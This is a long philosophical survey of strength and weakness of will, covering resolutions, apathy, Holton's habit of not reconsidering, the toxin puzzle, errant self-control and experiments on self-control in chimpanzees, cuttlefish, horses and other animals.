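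But the same inability can defeat a resolution. Frankfurt notes that someone may think an action is required of him and still find that he can't go through with it when the time comes. A man who has resolved to report his brother to the police might put the phone down every time he picks it up. He may endorse his love for his brother as fully as Luther endorsed his faith, so acting from what one cares about most doesn't guarantee persistence.

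Frankfurt thinks that people help to maintain their own motivation over time. Someone who cares about a goal wants to keep wanting it until she reaches it, and is disposed to refresh the desire if it starts to fade, whereas someone with an idle wish to flick away a crumb wouldn't mind if the wish disappeared. A smoker who cares about quitting might reread her doctor's letter when she notices that she worries less about her lungs than she did. She deliberately supplies herself with motivation, but she does so by acting on another desire, which is to keep wanting to quit. If that desire fades along with the first, she has no motivation to renew either of them.

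### Nietzsche's alternative

Friedrich Nietzsche rejected the idea of a will that supplies motivation. In a late note, he wrote that there is no will, and so neither a strong nor a weak one. He thought people call someone weak-willed when their many instincts have no order among them, so that they vacillate, and strong-willed when a single dominant instinct coordinates the others and gives them a definite direction. On this view, a strong-willed person needn't have more motivation in total than a weak-willed one, only more of it directed the same way.

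Lambert (2024) argues in *What Is Nietzschean Weakness of Will?* that Nietzsche mainly meant a failure to persist in one's intentions, rather than akrasia. On this reading, a dominant drive gives a person a stable "center of gravity", and without one she swings between competing intentions. Nietzsche is therefore trying to explain much the same thing as Holton, but he relies only on the drives, without Holton's additional capacity for willpower.

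Nietzsche can also account for inner struggle. *Willing and not being able* (2023) reads him as holding that the strongest feelings decide such conflicts, even when a person consciously tries to overcome one of them. So when Sue fights her craving, the opposition comes from another drive, perhaps pride or a fear of illness.

The view that a strong will consists of well-coordinated drives has some trouble with people dominated by a bad drive. An alcoholic who arranges his work, friends and money around drinking has well-coordinated drives, yet if he keeps resolving to stop and failing, he is a standard example of a weak will. A defender could reply that his drives aren't well coordinated as long as he keeps making the resolution. Whether this reply works depends on what ranks one drive above another, and *Willing and not being able* describes a dispute about that. Some scholars think the higher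 drive is the causally stronger one, which makes it hard to avoid ranking the alcoholic's drive to drink highest. Others think the lower drives recognise the higher one's authority. That might keep the drive to drink from ranking highest, but critics object that it treats drives as little people.

Nietzsche also gives people less credit for their strong wills than most philosophers do. In *Daybreak*, he wrote that chance experiences feed some drives and starve others. If so, someone whose drives are in good order may have done little to order them.

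### Apathy

People also fail to keep their resolutions when little tempts them to do otherwise. In *Temptation and Apathy*, Bermúdez, Berthelette and colleagues call this problem *apathy*. A person who is committed to something is apathetic if she believes she needs to act now, but her motivation would be too weak to get her started even if no other desire competed with it.

Bermúdez and colleagues give the example of Sanjay, who has promised himself that he will exercise today. There is nothing interesting on television, he has had enough of screens, and he doesn't feel tired, but he has no motivation to start. One might object that he is tempted to skip his exercise. Bermúdez and colleagues compare him with Annemarie, who has committed herself to crossing a glass bridge over a 500-metre drop and grows frightened as she approaches it. Annemarie has a strong motive to stay where she is, whereas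 Sanjay just lacks a motive to move.

They think that apathy and temptation also affect deliberation differently. Temptation makes people reopen questions they have settled, so a tempted Sanjay would ask himself whether tomorrow might be better. An apathetic Sanjay keeps wondering whether to run or go to the gym, and whether to leave in five minutes or after the next episode, but he never asks whether tomorrow might be better. Someone can also have both problems at once. He may make himself switch off a programme he is enjoying, then sit on the sofa with no more wish to exercise than before.

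The line between the two isn't always clear. Bermúdez and colleagues treat the strength of a motive as depending on the reward a person expects from an action minus the effort it will take, and they describe apathetic people as less sensitive to reward and more sensitive to effort. If Sanjay stays put because exercise looks like hard work, wanting to avoid the work could count as a weak temptation. Nietzsche would probably have said so, since he thought every impulse to act has to overcome at least the pleasure of idleness. But if exercise doesn't appeal to Sanjay, it is hard to find any rival desire he could remove.

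Bermúdez and colleagues tested whether ordinary people respond differently to apathy and temptation. They recruited 25 people online, who each read two stories about each problem and wrote down five things they would do in each case to keep the commitment. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis sorted the answers into ways of changing one's situation and ways of changing one's own thinking. The mix of answers differed between the two problems, and the difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.17). For apathy, people mostly suggested changing how they thought, for instance by breaking a large task into smaller ones. For temptation, they leaned towards changing the situation, but this preference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.1). Removing something from the situation was the most common answer to temptation and the least common answer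 to apathy.

The study had only 25 participants, and its statistics seem to treat their several hundred answers as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. No one asked the participants to distinguish apathy from temptation, but they gave different advice for each. This makes sense, because hiding the biscuits helps someone who wants them but not someone who doesn't feel like running.

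### Whether apathetic people must supply their own motivation

Apathy seems to give stronger support than temptation to the claim that persistence requires self-supplied motivation. Sue can refuse a cigarette by weakening or suppressing her craving, without strengthening her wish to be healthy. Sanjay, who is apathetic about exercise, has no craving to suppress, so it seems he will start only if his motivation to exercise increases.

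Most of the remedies Bermúdez and colleagues suggest, however, rely on motivation from somewhere else. If Sanjay promises himself a nice dinner afterwards or listens to a good audiobook while he exercises, his new motive comes from something he already wanted. If he arranges to meet a friend at the gym, some of his motivation comes from not wanting to let the friend down.

Another of their remedies may need no extra motivation. Sanjay can make his intention more specific by deciding when to leave (3:15), which exercises to do and what to listen to. Holton mentions good evidence that resolutions are far less effective without such plans. If Sanjay stays on the sofa because apathy prolongs his deliberation about how to exercise, a specific plan settles those questions in advance.

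It is harder to see what to do when nothing appeals to a person, because no dinner or audiobook can then supply the motivation. Clinical apathy, which often accompanies Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and depression, can come close to this because it tends to reduce motivation for goal-directed action in general.

Bernard Williams held that our projects give us a reason to go on living. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of the seriously depressed, who need "a special push" and have to supply themselves with projects to get it. Other people want to go on living anyway, and take up projects partly because they would prefer not to be bored. If he is right, most people never have to supply their own motivation to go on living, and those who do will find it hard, because someone who cares about nothing has no basis for choosing one project over another. Frankfurt says that no one can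 pull himself up by his own bootstraps when deciding what to care about.

Henden is more hopeful. He thinks that if an earlier intention can keep Sue going while she is depressed, she may gradually come to care about her life again as she succeeds in controlling herself. She would then have produced the new motivation herself, but over weeks and through her own actions, much as the teacher might come to care about her river.

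Apathy also gives some reason to doubt that people can create motivation just by willing it. If they could, Sanjay should be able to overcome his apathy fairly easily, since he sincerely wants to keep his promise to himself. Someone who believes people have this power could answer that apathy impairs it. Bermúdez and colleagues report research linking apathy to problems in brain regions that process reward and evaluate actions. This research doesn't rule out that answer, but it fits the simpler view that Sanjay's motivation depends on how rewarding and how tiring he expects exercise to be.

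### Experiments on self-chosen and imposed goals

Psychologists have done a lot of research on outside rewards and on whether people endorse their goals. *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, published by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett in 1973, reports an experiment with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The researchers promised some of the children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, with no certificates on offer, these children spent about 9% of their free time drawing with the pens, compared with about 17% for children who had received nothing and 18% for children who had received a certificate as a surprise.

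*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan, 1999) combined the results of 128 experiments. In a typical experiment, people do an interesting task, such as a puzzle, with or without a reward. The experimenter then leaves them alone to see whether they carry on. Rewards for doing the task at all reduced this later persistence (*d* = −0.40), as did rewards for finishing it (−0.36) and for doing it well (−0.28). Praise increased it (0.33).

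Paying people for what they already enjoy can make them enjoy it less, which is a good reason not to do it. Few people enjoy giving up cigarettes, though, so a bonus for quitting carries less of this risk. Kevin Volpp and his colleagues tested such a bonus in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation* (2009). They gave 878 employees of an American company information about programmes for quitting, and offered half of them up to $750 as well. After 9 or 12 months, 14.7% of those offered money had stopped smoking, compared with 5.0% of the others. Six months later, when the payments had ended, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%. Some people evidently relapsed once the money stopped, but those who had been offered it were still more than twice as likely to have quit. An outside reward can therefore start people on a goal that some of them keep pursuing without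 it.

Psychologists usually study endorsement by asking people why they are pursuing a goal. People have "want-to" reasons when the goal is enjoyable or matters to them, and "have-to" reasons when others demand it or they would feel guilty or ashamed if they didn't pursue it. Since guilt and shame come from the person too, the two kinds of reasons differ mainly in whether the person endorses them.

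Marina Milyavskaya, Michael Inzlicht and their colleagues compared want-to and have-to motivation in four studies, published in 2015 as *Saying "No" to Temptation*. They measured people's automatic reactions to temptations that would disrupt their goals, and in one study asked people repeatedly about their desires during daily life. People with stronger want-to motivation felt less drawn to these temptations and met fewer obstacles, which helped explain why they were more likely to reach their goals. People with stronger have-to motivation met more obstacles and had more tempting desires. In *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017), Milyavskaya and Inzlicht followed students through a semester. Students who experienced more temptation were less likely to reach their goals, and how much effort they put into resisting it made no difference.

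These findings suggest that endorsing a goal helps people persist mainly by reducing how often they need a strong will. A smoker who wants to quit for the sake of her running may crave cigarettes less than one who is quitting because her husband insists. But the daily-life evidence is weaker than experimental evidence would be, because people choose many of their own goals and may endorse the ones that conflict least with their other desires.

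None of this research tests whether people can create motivation by willing it. The experimenters varied rewards or asked people for their reasons. A student who reports strong want-to reasons for studying chemistry may simply like chemistry.

### What strength of will does require

A weaker requirement seems right for strength of will, though not for persistence in general: the person has to be the one who keeps the resolution. If someone shouts "Fire!" just as the smoker reaches for a cigarette, she has a strong motive of her own to leave it, but she hasn't kept her resolution, because the alarm has only interrupted her.

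A person's resolution has to be her own, but not every motive that helps her keep it has to be. Suppose a smoker refuses cigarettes because she dreads her mother's scorn. If she deliberately pictures her mother's face because she has resolved not to smoke, she is using the dread to keep her resolution, and she deserves some credit even though she despises the dread. If she has forgotten the resolution and is simply afraid of her mother, she deserves less. Likewise, the call-centre worker needn't endorse working for money in general, as long as she thinks of her wages as part of her plan to clear her debts.

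This requirement doesn't specify where the motivation originally came from, and meeting it doesn't make anyone's motivation stronger. Someone with severe apathy may have a resolution that is entirely her own and still not manage to get up.

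## When holding on is reasonable and when it is stubborn

A resolution can be entirely a person's own and still not be worth keeping. In Holton's example, a man vows to go two days without water, and he is merely stubborn if he holds out for the second day. The smoker who refuses a cigarette on Wednesday may be just as uncomfortable, so we need to explain why she isn't stubborn too.

Judgement shift makes this hard. Suppose that by nine o'clock she sincerely thinks one cigarette would be best. If she smokes, she is weak-willed, but if she refuses, she acts against her better judgement, which looks like akrasia. Her craving doesn't by itself make the new judgement irrational. In "Rational Resolve" (2004), as summarised in his *Bibliography*, Holton accepts that temptation can change people's beliefs in ways that aren't necessarily irrational. For example, she may come to believe that a cigarette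 would calm her down, which is probably true.

### The habit of not reconsidering

Holton answers that if the smoker holds out in the right way, her judgement hasn't changed. She would decide in favour of the cigarette if she thought it over, but she doesn't, so she has no new judgement to act against. If she reopened the question, her resolution would be just one consideration among many, and smoking might well be the reasonable conclusion, but it can still be reasonable for her not to reopen it.

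*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes an imaginary god who punishes everyone who does a long division correctly. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, but they would have to become irrational. Or they could avoid long division whenever possible, which would be a nuisance but not irrational. Someone who keeps reconsidering her resolution and always makes herself decide in its favour is like the people who train themselves to get the answers wrong, while someone who doesn't reconsider is like the people who avoid long division.

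Holton defends the habit because he thinks it helps people achieve their long-term goals. The research linking children's self-control to their later success looks weaker than it did when he wrote, but he is probably right, because someone who reopened every decision whenever she was tired or tempted would finish very little.

This defends the habit, but not every refusal that results from it. If Wednesday happens to be the one night when a cigarette would do the smoker more good than harm, she will still refuse it. Holton claims only that she isn't irrational to do so.

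Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes the philosopher Sarah Paul's objection that the smoker has to remember her reasons for quitting, find them weak compared with the appeal of the cigarette, and still see nothing to decide. Paul calls this "a very difficult state of mind to consciously maintain, bordering on bad faith". Holton would presumably say that Paul has described someone who is already reconsidering. But a smoker on her fourth attempt to quit may know quite well what she would conclude if she thought about it, and it is hard to see how she could know that without having more or less concluded it.

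### Whether deciding can create a reason

Holton also describes a young, healthy smoker who wants to quit soon and would very much enjoy her usual cigarette this morning. Smoking it is reasonable if she has resolved to quit next week, but not if she has resolved to quit today. The two cases differ only in what she decided, so the decision alone seems to give her a reason not to smoke. Bratman calls this *bootstrapping* and thinks it unacceptable. If intending to do something alone gave people a reason to do it, anyone could acquire a reason to walk to work backwards just by deciding to.

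One reply is that resolutions are an exception. If she smokes this morning, she will trust her next resolution less, and her willpower may suffer too. She would not face these harms if she had chosen next week. Holton thinks they matter, but that they won't necessarily outweigh the pleasure of the cigarette.

His main reply is that a resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, rather than a reason not to smoke. Deciding still seems to create a reason of some kind. But this reason depends on it being generally useful not to reconsider such decisions, so she can't get one just by deciding to do something pointless.

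Bales and Handfield (2021) go further and defend the view that resolutions do give people reasons to act. In their example, the Cookie Monster has resolved not to eat a cookie, but his beliefs and desires favour eating it. They say he may surely be rational in keeping a resolution that he made to resist this very temptation.

Their view seems less strange when resolutions are compared with promises, because people routinely give themselves reasons to do things by promising to do them. Many people think of a resolution as a promise to oneself. But Liberman (2016) notes in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that some philosophers doubt such promises can bind anyone, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. The smoker is both, so she could release herself at the party.

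*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) proposes instead that resoluteness can be rational because a tempted person should attend to her disagreement with her own past judgement. On Wednesday the smoker thinks she should smoke, but on Sunday, when she had no craving to bias her, she thought she shouldn't. This gives her some reason to doubt her present view, as a sensible friend's disagreement would. It involves no bootstrapping, because her earlier judgement is evidence about what is best. The proposal works less well for the young smoker, who just had to pick a day to quit and never judged that today was better than next week.

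### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a thought experiment, quoted in Somers (2010), *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, about an eccentric billionaire. Suppose he offers the smoker a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money.

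In the toxin puzzle, a woman is offered a million dollars if she intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make her ill for a day. She would gladly be ill for a day for that much money, so she has an excellent reason to form the intention. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows this tonight, so it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to drink it. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor takes one lesson of the puzzle to be that it is irrational to intend to do what you know will be irrational.

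Her intention would be much like a resolution, because she would form it expecting to be reluctant later and would be better off for having formed it. On a theory that people should keep every resolution they had good reason to make, they should refuse cigarettes, but they should also drink the toxin.

Some philosophers argue that if intending to drink is rational, then drinking is too, so a rational person can form the intention and collect the money. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) describes this as arguably the most popular approach, and rejects it. Bratman is also convinced that drinking would be irrational. This seems right, because drinking the toxin does nothing to earn the money, whereas refusing cigarettes protects the smoker's lungs.

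Bratman therefore wants a test that supports resisting temptation without supporting drinking the toxin. He asks whether the agent would later regret giving in, as his diner would regret a second glass of wine. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin won't regret it, and will probably be glad. Bratman thinks these later attitudes matter because a person who makes plans has to care how they turn out, not only what she wants partway through.

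The regret test handles both cases well, but people can regret the wrong things. Yao describes an example of Alison McIntyre's in which a newlywed resolves not to look at an attractive stranger on the bus, then peeks again. The newlywed may feel guilty all day even if the resolution was absurdly strict. The man who goes without water might be proud of himself for years. And a smoker who gives in may become so good at defending her habit that she never regrets it. Expected regret is useful but inconclusive evidence that a resolution is worth keeping.

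Holton is less definite than Bratman about the toxin. He agrees that anyone who reconsiders should decide not to drink it, but he is unsure whether reconsidering is rational. The intention has lost its point now that the money is in the bank, which is a reason to reconsider. But the person formed the intention precisely to overcome their reluctance to be ill.

Holton adds that the offer is so unusual that nobody has developed a habit for dealing with it. If a perverse god gave food and shelter only to people who intended to suffer pointlessly afterwards, parents would sensibly teach their children not to reconsider such intentions. Exchanging favours is a more ordinary case. If one neighbour has already helped the other move house, the second may have nothing to gain by helping in return. But nobody would help first unless people tended to do their part without reconsidering. The example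 supports the habit of not reconsidering, though the second neighbour also has a reason to help that is missing from the billionaire's offer, which is that he owes the first neighbour something.

### Whether temptation spreads

In his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions. Someone who gives up donuts intends not to eat them and also intends not to reconsider that intention. Liberman argues that temptation undermines both intentions.

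Her argument relies on a principle about means and ends. If someone thinks she has a reason to spend a long weekend in New York, and flying is the only sensible way to get there from Los Angeles, she will think she has an equally strong reason to buy a plane ticket. Now suppose that a donut tempts her:

- It seems to her that she has a reason to eat it, and so a reason to intend to eat it.
- She can't rationally intend both to eat it and not to eat it, so she seems to have a reason to drop her earlier intention. To drop it rationally, she must first reconsider it.
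- She can't rationally reconsider it while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up that second intention as well.

Since the apparent reason keeps its full strength at each step, the second intention gives her no extra protection.

The argument shows that temptation can seem to give her a reason to reconsider, but not that this reason outweighs her reasons not to. It also applies to someone who is working out what it makes sense to do, and a well-trained habit might stop her before she got that far.

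Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. It would be irrational to reconsider while intending not to, but people can act against a desire without being irrational. A reason to reconsider therefore isn't automatically a reason to give up the desire. She thinks the desire can survive temptation because it comes from wanting to be an effective agent, someone who carries out her plans. This is close to the desire to be resolute that a Humean might rely on.

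Bruxvoort doubts that this desire would withstand temptation either. Being an effective agent doesn't require keeping every resolution. A runner who never departs from her training plan is likely to become injured or exhausted. Paul adds that most people don't want to govern themselves perfectly, because they also value spontaneity and sometimes losing control.

Bruxvoort thinks people should work on their desires. She uses "resolve" for a virtue that involves a person's inclinations as well as her decisions. In her example, Bri has resolved to eat at home all weekend to save money, and friends invite her to her favourite restaurant. If Bri has resolve, she can still feel the attraction of going, but she keeps her savings in mind and recognises that she made the resolution with such invitations in view. She has also come to want what she resolved to do. People can encourage such desires in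 themselves. Someone who wants to love running might start by listening to dance music as she runs, and pay attention to what is good about running until she enjoys it for its own sake.

This fits the evidence that people who want to pursue their goals face less temptation. But it makes the resolute person rather like Aristotle's temperate person, and it does little to help a smoker on her third day without cigarettes. Bruxvoort accepts that simply ignoring temptation may be appropriate in the short run, which is when the smoker most needs Holton's habit.

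Bruxvoort also agrees with Paul that someone who keeps reconsidering her decisions is failing to live well, rather than breaking a rule of rationality. If so, a person who occasionally drops a resolution for no particular reason may not be acting irrationally.

### Keeping a bad resolution

Yao thinks philosophers have been too quick to assume that strength of will is always reasonable. She imagines that she and a friend watch a film about the 1981 Irish hunger strike and then dare each other to go a week and a half without food. The friend lasts three days, while Yao gives up at ten o'clock on the first morning. On Holton's view neither of them was weak-willed, because both resolutions were silly, but Yao's will seems much weaker than her friend's.

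On Yao's account, a weak-willed person is worse than a normal adult at withstanding pleasures and pains that interfere with what she is trying to do. A shy woman who resolves to be lively at a formal dinner and then barely speaks has failed to keep a reasonable resolution, but Yao would not call her weak-willed. A strong-willed person is good at withstanding pleasures and pains, and is also not indecisive, easily distracted or easily flustered by awkwardness.

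An agent can be strong-willed in doing what she thinks is wrong. In Yao's example of *strong-willed akrasia*, Tom Sawyer dares his cousin Mary to steal a pie that Aunt Polly has left to cool. Mary knows she shouldn't, and she doesn't even want the pie. But Tom calls her a goody-goody, and she resolves to take it. She is frightened and already feels guilty, so she has to take a deep breath before she runs past the window and grabs the pie.

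Yao concludes that strength of will is an *executive virtue*, like efficiency or decisiveness. It helps people do what they are trying to do, whether or not they should be doing it. We can admire Mary's nerve and still think Aunt Polly should punish her. Yao adds that people like Mary may be weak in another way, because they give in so easily to dares.

This seems right about strength of will as a trait, but it doesn't make Mary's persistence reasonable. Holton argues that it can be reasonable not to reconsider a resolution because the resolution can protect a good judgement from a craving that would corrupt it. Mary had no such judgement to protect, because she already thought the theft was wrong when she resolved to commit it. If guilt made her reconsider, that would be good for her. The same is true of the teenager who thinks smoking is stupid but makes himself take it up. He has a strong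 will in Yao's sense without showing strength of will in Holton's.

But "reasonable" can't just mean "right". Holton says that Huckleberry Finn plausibly shows weakness of will when he abandons his resolve to turn Jim in, although hardly anyone now thinks Huck should have kept it. Unlike Mary's resolution, Huck's at least made sense to the person who made it.

### The boy who steels himself

Someone who uses self-control to act against his better judgement shows what Mele calls *errant self-control*. Mele thinks Bruce does this when he steels himself for the break-in.

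Henden rejects this description because he thinks self-control means controlling one's *self*, which he identifies with the desires and values that a person endorses and would defend with reasons. Bruce's desire to join in pulls him away from these, so he controls his action but not himself. Henden suggests that Bruce may have too much willpower, since a more timid boy might have run home and so done what he thought best.

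In *Value-deflationist self-control*, Koi (2026) takes the opposite view. Koi defines self-control as whatever people do to keep their behaviour in line with an intention when another motive competes with it, whatever they think of the intention. In one of Koi's examples, an injured athlete called Jenny thinks it would be best to retire, and can afford to, but keeps up her painful training and strict diet. In another, Joanna wants to yell at her husband's racist cousin, whom he has invited for the holidays. She thinks the cousin deserves it, but also that it would be wrong to hurt him. She holds back without knowing whether that is the better choice, so she seems to be controlling herself without a better judgement to follow.

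Koi thinks such cases are common, partly because conditions such as ADHD and depression can make it harder both to rank options and to stick to one. If self-control required a ranking, people who couldn't decide what was best would be unable to exercise it. Koi also points out that being torn makes self-control harder. Joanna can't remind herself why keeping quiet is better, the way a smoker can remind herself why refusing a cigarette is better.

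Mele tries to fit Bruce into the usual picture by suggesting that he may also value fortitude, for example, and think it better to carry out his decision than to run away. Koi replies that with enough imagination we can redescribe anyone this way. We could say, for example, that a dieter who refuses cake really values the cake more and is only giving in to social pressure to be thin.

Henden and Koi disagree mainly about a word, since both accept that Bruce has some ability to keep to his intention. Koi's usage is more convenient, because we can say Joanna controlled herself without first working out what she really values. Henden's fits the natural thought that a boy who lets his friends talk him into burglary is not in control of himself. On either view, the ability that helps the smoker refuse a cigarette can also help someone commit a crime, so having a lot of it doesn't show that a person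 is right to persist.

### Telling strength of will from obstinacy

Bruxvoort quotes some rules of thumb from Holton that help to distinguish reasonable persistence from stubbornness. It is reasonable for agents to tend not to reconsider a resolution when they face the temptations it was meant to overcome, or when their judgement will be worse than it was when they made the resolution. It is reasonable for them to tend to reconsider when the reasons for the resolution no longer hold, when circumstances differ importantly from what they expected, or when they made an important mistake in their original reasoning.

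The smoker at the party expected her craving, and it makes her a worse judge of whether to smoke, so she should not reconsider her decision. The man who vowed to go without water hadn't expected to be nearly so thirsty, and he has very little to gain by holding out. The person who intends to drink the toxin already has a million dollars in the bank, which is what she wanted from the intention.

These rules don't require anyone to keep a question closed for good. A strong-willed smoker and an obstinate one may both refuse to discuss their plans at a party. But the strong-willed smoker can ask herself on a quiet Sunday morning whether her plan is working, and change it if it isn't. Dewey's obstinate man avoids the question even then. He is rather like the dogmatist Beddor discusses, who holds that once you know something, you can rationally disregard any future evidence against it.

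Tempted people are good at finding exceptions. A smoker who resolved on Sunday to quit may tell herself that her circumstances have changed because she hadn't expected such a hard week. She could ask whether she would have made the same resolution if she had known how hard the week would be. Usually she would have, since people who quit smoking expect some bad weeks.

Sometimes this doesn't help. Suppose a runner has resolved to follow a marathon training plan however much it hurts, and in the ninth week her knee starts to ache. She resolved to put up with ordinary soreness, but she should stop if the ache is an injury. She can't tell which it is without thinking about it, and her wish for a day off may bias her thinking.

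## Whether animals can be strong-willed or weak-willed

The runner with the sore knee has a general rule, to run through soreness but not through injury, and is trying to apply it to a particular ache. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that animals can't be akratic, or weak-willed, because they have no such general rules. His akratic man holds a general opinion that he should not taste something. The man also thinks that sweet things are pleasant and that this thing is sweet, and his appetite leads him to eat it. An animal has only imagination and memories of particular things, so it has no general opinion to violate when it eats the same food.

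Aristotle may be right that animals have no general opinions, but Davidson's definition of akrasia doesn't require them. A dieter who thinks he should leave this slice of cake can be akratic in eating it, even if he has no view about cake in general. An animal would still have to weigh its options and reach a judgment that it could then act against.

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt distinguished people from animals in another way. He called a creature a *wanton* if it has desires but doesn't want any particular one of them to move it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* compares two drug addicts. One wants the drug and also wants that desire not to move him, but takes the drug because his craving is too strong. The other is a wanton, who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him. Frankfurt thought that all non-human animals are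 wantons, though he allowed that a wanton can reason about how to get what it wants. According to notes from Pomona College, he thought it was a strength of his theory that it explains why people are reluctant to say that animals have free will.

If animals are wantons, they probably can't make resolutions either. A smoker who resolves on Sunday to resist Wednesday's craving wants that craving not to move her, and a wanton has no wants about which of its desires move it. But Frankfurt's distinction doesn't settle whether animals are wantons, because whether a chimpanzee, for example, cares which of its desires it acts on is partly an empirical question.

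### Animals that wait

In 2007 Theodore Evans and Michael Beran tested four chimpanzees with a dispenser that delivered a sweet every 30 seconds until the chimpanzee reached for the pile. Scientific American reports that the chimpanzees collected about 17 sweets when they had toys, such as magazines and toothbrushes, and about 11 when they didn't. That means they waited roughly eight and a half minutes with toys and five and a half without.

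When Evans and Beran gave the chimpanzees toys while sweets piled up out of reach, the animals had nothing to resist, and three of the four played less than when they could reach the sweets. They seem to have distracted themselves deliberately when they needed to, much like the most patient children in Mischel's experiments. Brian Hare, quoted in BioEd Online's *Chimps practise self control*, suggested that low-ranking chimpanzees may pass the time this way while they wait their turn for fruit.

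Another explanation is that sweets within reach made the chimpanzees restless, so they handled whatever was nearby. In *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?* (2012), chimpanzees did not wait longer when they had physical access to a partner, and they rarely interacted. If they were looking for a distraction, one might have expected a partner to distract them at least as well as an object such as a toothbrush.

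Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021), in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, tested six nine-month-old cuttlefish, after two others refused to take part. Each could eat a piece of king prawn immediately or wait for a live grass shrimp, which it liked better. The delay started at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10, and the longest delay each cuttlefish tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. The cuttlefish turned their bodies away from the prawn while they waited, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks*. In trials where waiting couldn't earn the shrimp, Smithsonian magazine's *Cuttlefish Show Impressive Ability to Exert Self-Control* reports that they took the prawn, so they hadn't just learned to sit still whenever they saw food.

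Horses are much less patient. Von der Tann, Palme and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between inhibitory control and coping behaviour in horses*, offered 31 mares one piece of carrot now or five after a delay. The median horse waited at most two seconds, and the best waited 20, the longest delay tested. Horses that pawed the ground or turned their heads away waited more often. *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs' success* (2017) reported a similar pattern in dogs that looked away from the food, lay down or kept their distance.

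Looking away may help these animals to wait, but a horse that isn't very interested in the nearer carrot is also more likely to look elsewhere. The chimpanzee experiment is better evidence that distraction helps, because the experimenters decided when the toys were available.

### What else the experiments might measure

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, sets three conditions for a test of self-control. The animal must know of at least two options and be able to get either. It must prefer one of them when all else is equal. The preferred option must also take more to get, usually more time but sometimes more effort.

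By this standard, the best-known comparison of species didn't test self-control. In 2014 Evan MacLean and his colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to get food out of an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenters then used a transparent tube, and the animal still had to go round to the end rather than reach straight for the food it could see. In the other task, the animal repeatedly found food in one place and then watched the experimenters move it to another. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, and MacLean and his colleagues drew conclusions about the evolution of self-control. Beran objects that an animal that bumps into the transparent tube has only failed to hold back a movement, and hasn't settled for a smaller reward that it can have sooner.

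*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) found that birds with much smaller brains can hold back such movements as well as great apes can. It isn't clear that MacLean's two tasks measure the same ability. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025), a review of 143 papers, notes that species that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, but a later analysis of individual animals found no correlation. It also describes New Caledonian crows that did about as well as non-human primates at the moved-food task after learning to follow food in a person's hand. Untrained birds may therefore fail because they lose track of the food, rather than because they can't resist going to the old place.

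Even in tests that meet Beran's conditions, an animal may wait simply because it would rather have the larger reward later. Jeffrey Stevens compared how long 13 primate species would wait, and Beran reports that species with bigger bodies and brains, longer lives and larger ranges waited longer. One hypothesis is that small animals burn energy faster, so they lose more by waiting. If so, a large ape could outwait a small monkey without having a stronger will.

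*Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans* (2025) found that this roundworm rejects many of the patches of food it comes across, even when there is only one patch to find. The study compares this with delayed gratification and suggests that either delaying gratification takes less thought than people had assumed or we have underestimated the worm. The first explanation seems much more likely, and if so, passing up food for the chance of something better is poor evidence of a will.

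In *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) argue that only monkeys and apes have "strategic" self-control, which means holding back for a future reward that one can only imagine. Their main evidence is that, in MacLean's data, only monkeys and apes did better than chance at finding the moved food. This is odd evidence for strategic self-control, because the animal sees where the food goes and doesn't have to wait for it. They treat cuttlefish's success at delaying gratification as a foraging skill that may be widespread, although they earlier gave delay of gratification as an example of strategic self-control.

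### Acting against a judgement

To find out whether a smoker is akratic, we can ask her what she thinks best, but we usually have to infer what a monkey thinks best from what it chooses. If it takes the smaller reward, the obvious conclusion is that it preferred that reward at that moment.

The closest animal case to akrasia may be the overfed animal that keeps working for food out of habit. If animals have several decision systems, as Haas thinks people do, the animal's deliberative system may assign the food almost no value while its habitual system makes it continue. This resembles Davidson getting out of bed to brush his teeth. But Davidson had concluded that he should stay in bed, whereas the animal may not have considered whether to stop. Assigning the food a low value isn't the same as judging that it should stop working, so the evidence doesn't show that animals are akratic.

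### Choosing to wait and then giving up

An animal might be weak-willed without being akratic if it could give up a resolution. Beran, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Can Wait, When They Choose To*, used a task that comes close to testing this. The animal chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. If it chooses the larger one, pieces of food arrive within its reach one at a time and stop coming as soon as it eats any, so an animal that gives in early can end up with less than the smaller reward it turned down. Beran reports that capuchin monkeys often did this, while chimpanzees often chose the larger reward and waited for all of it.

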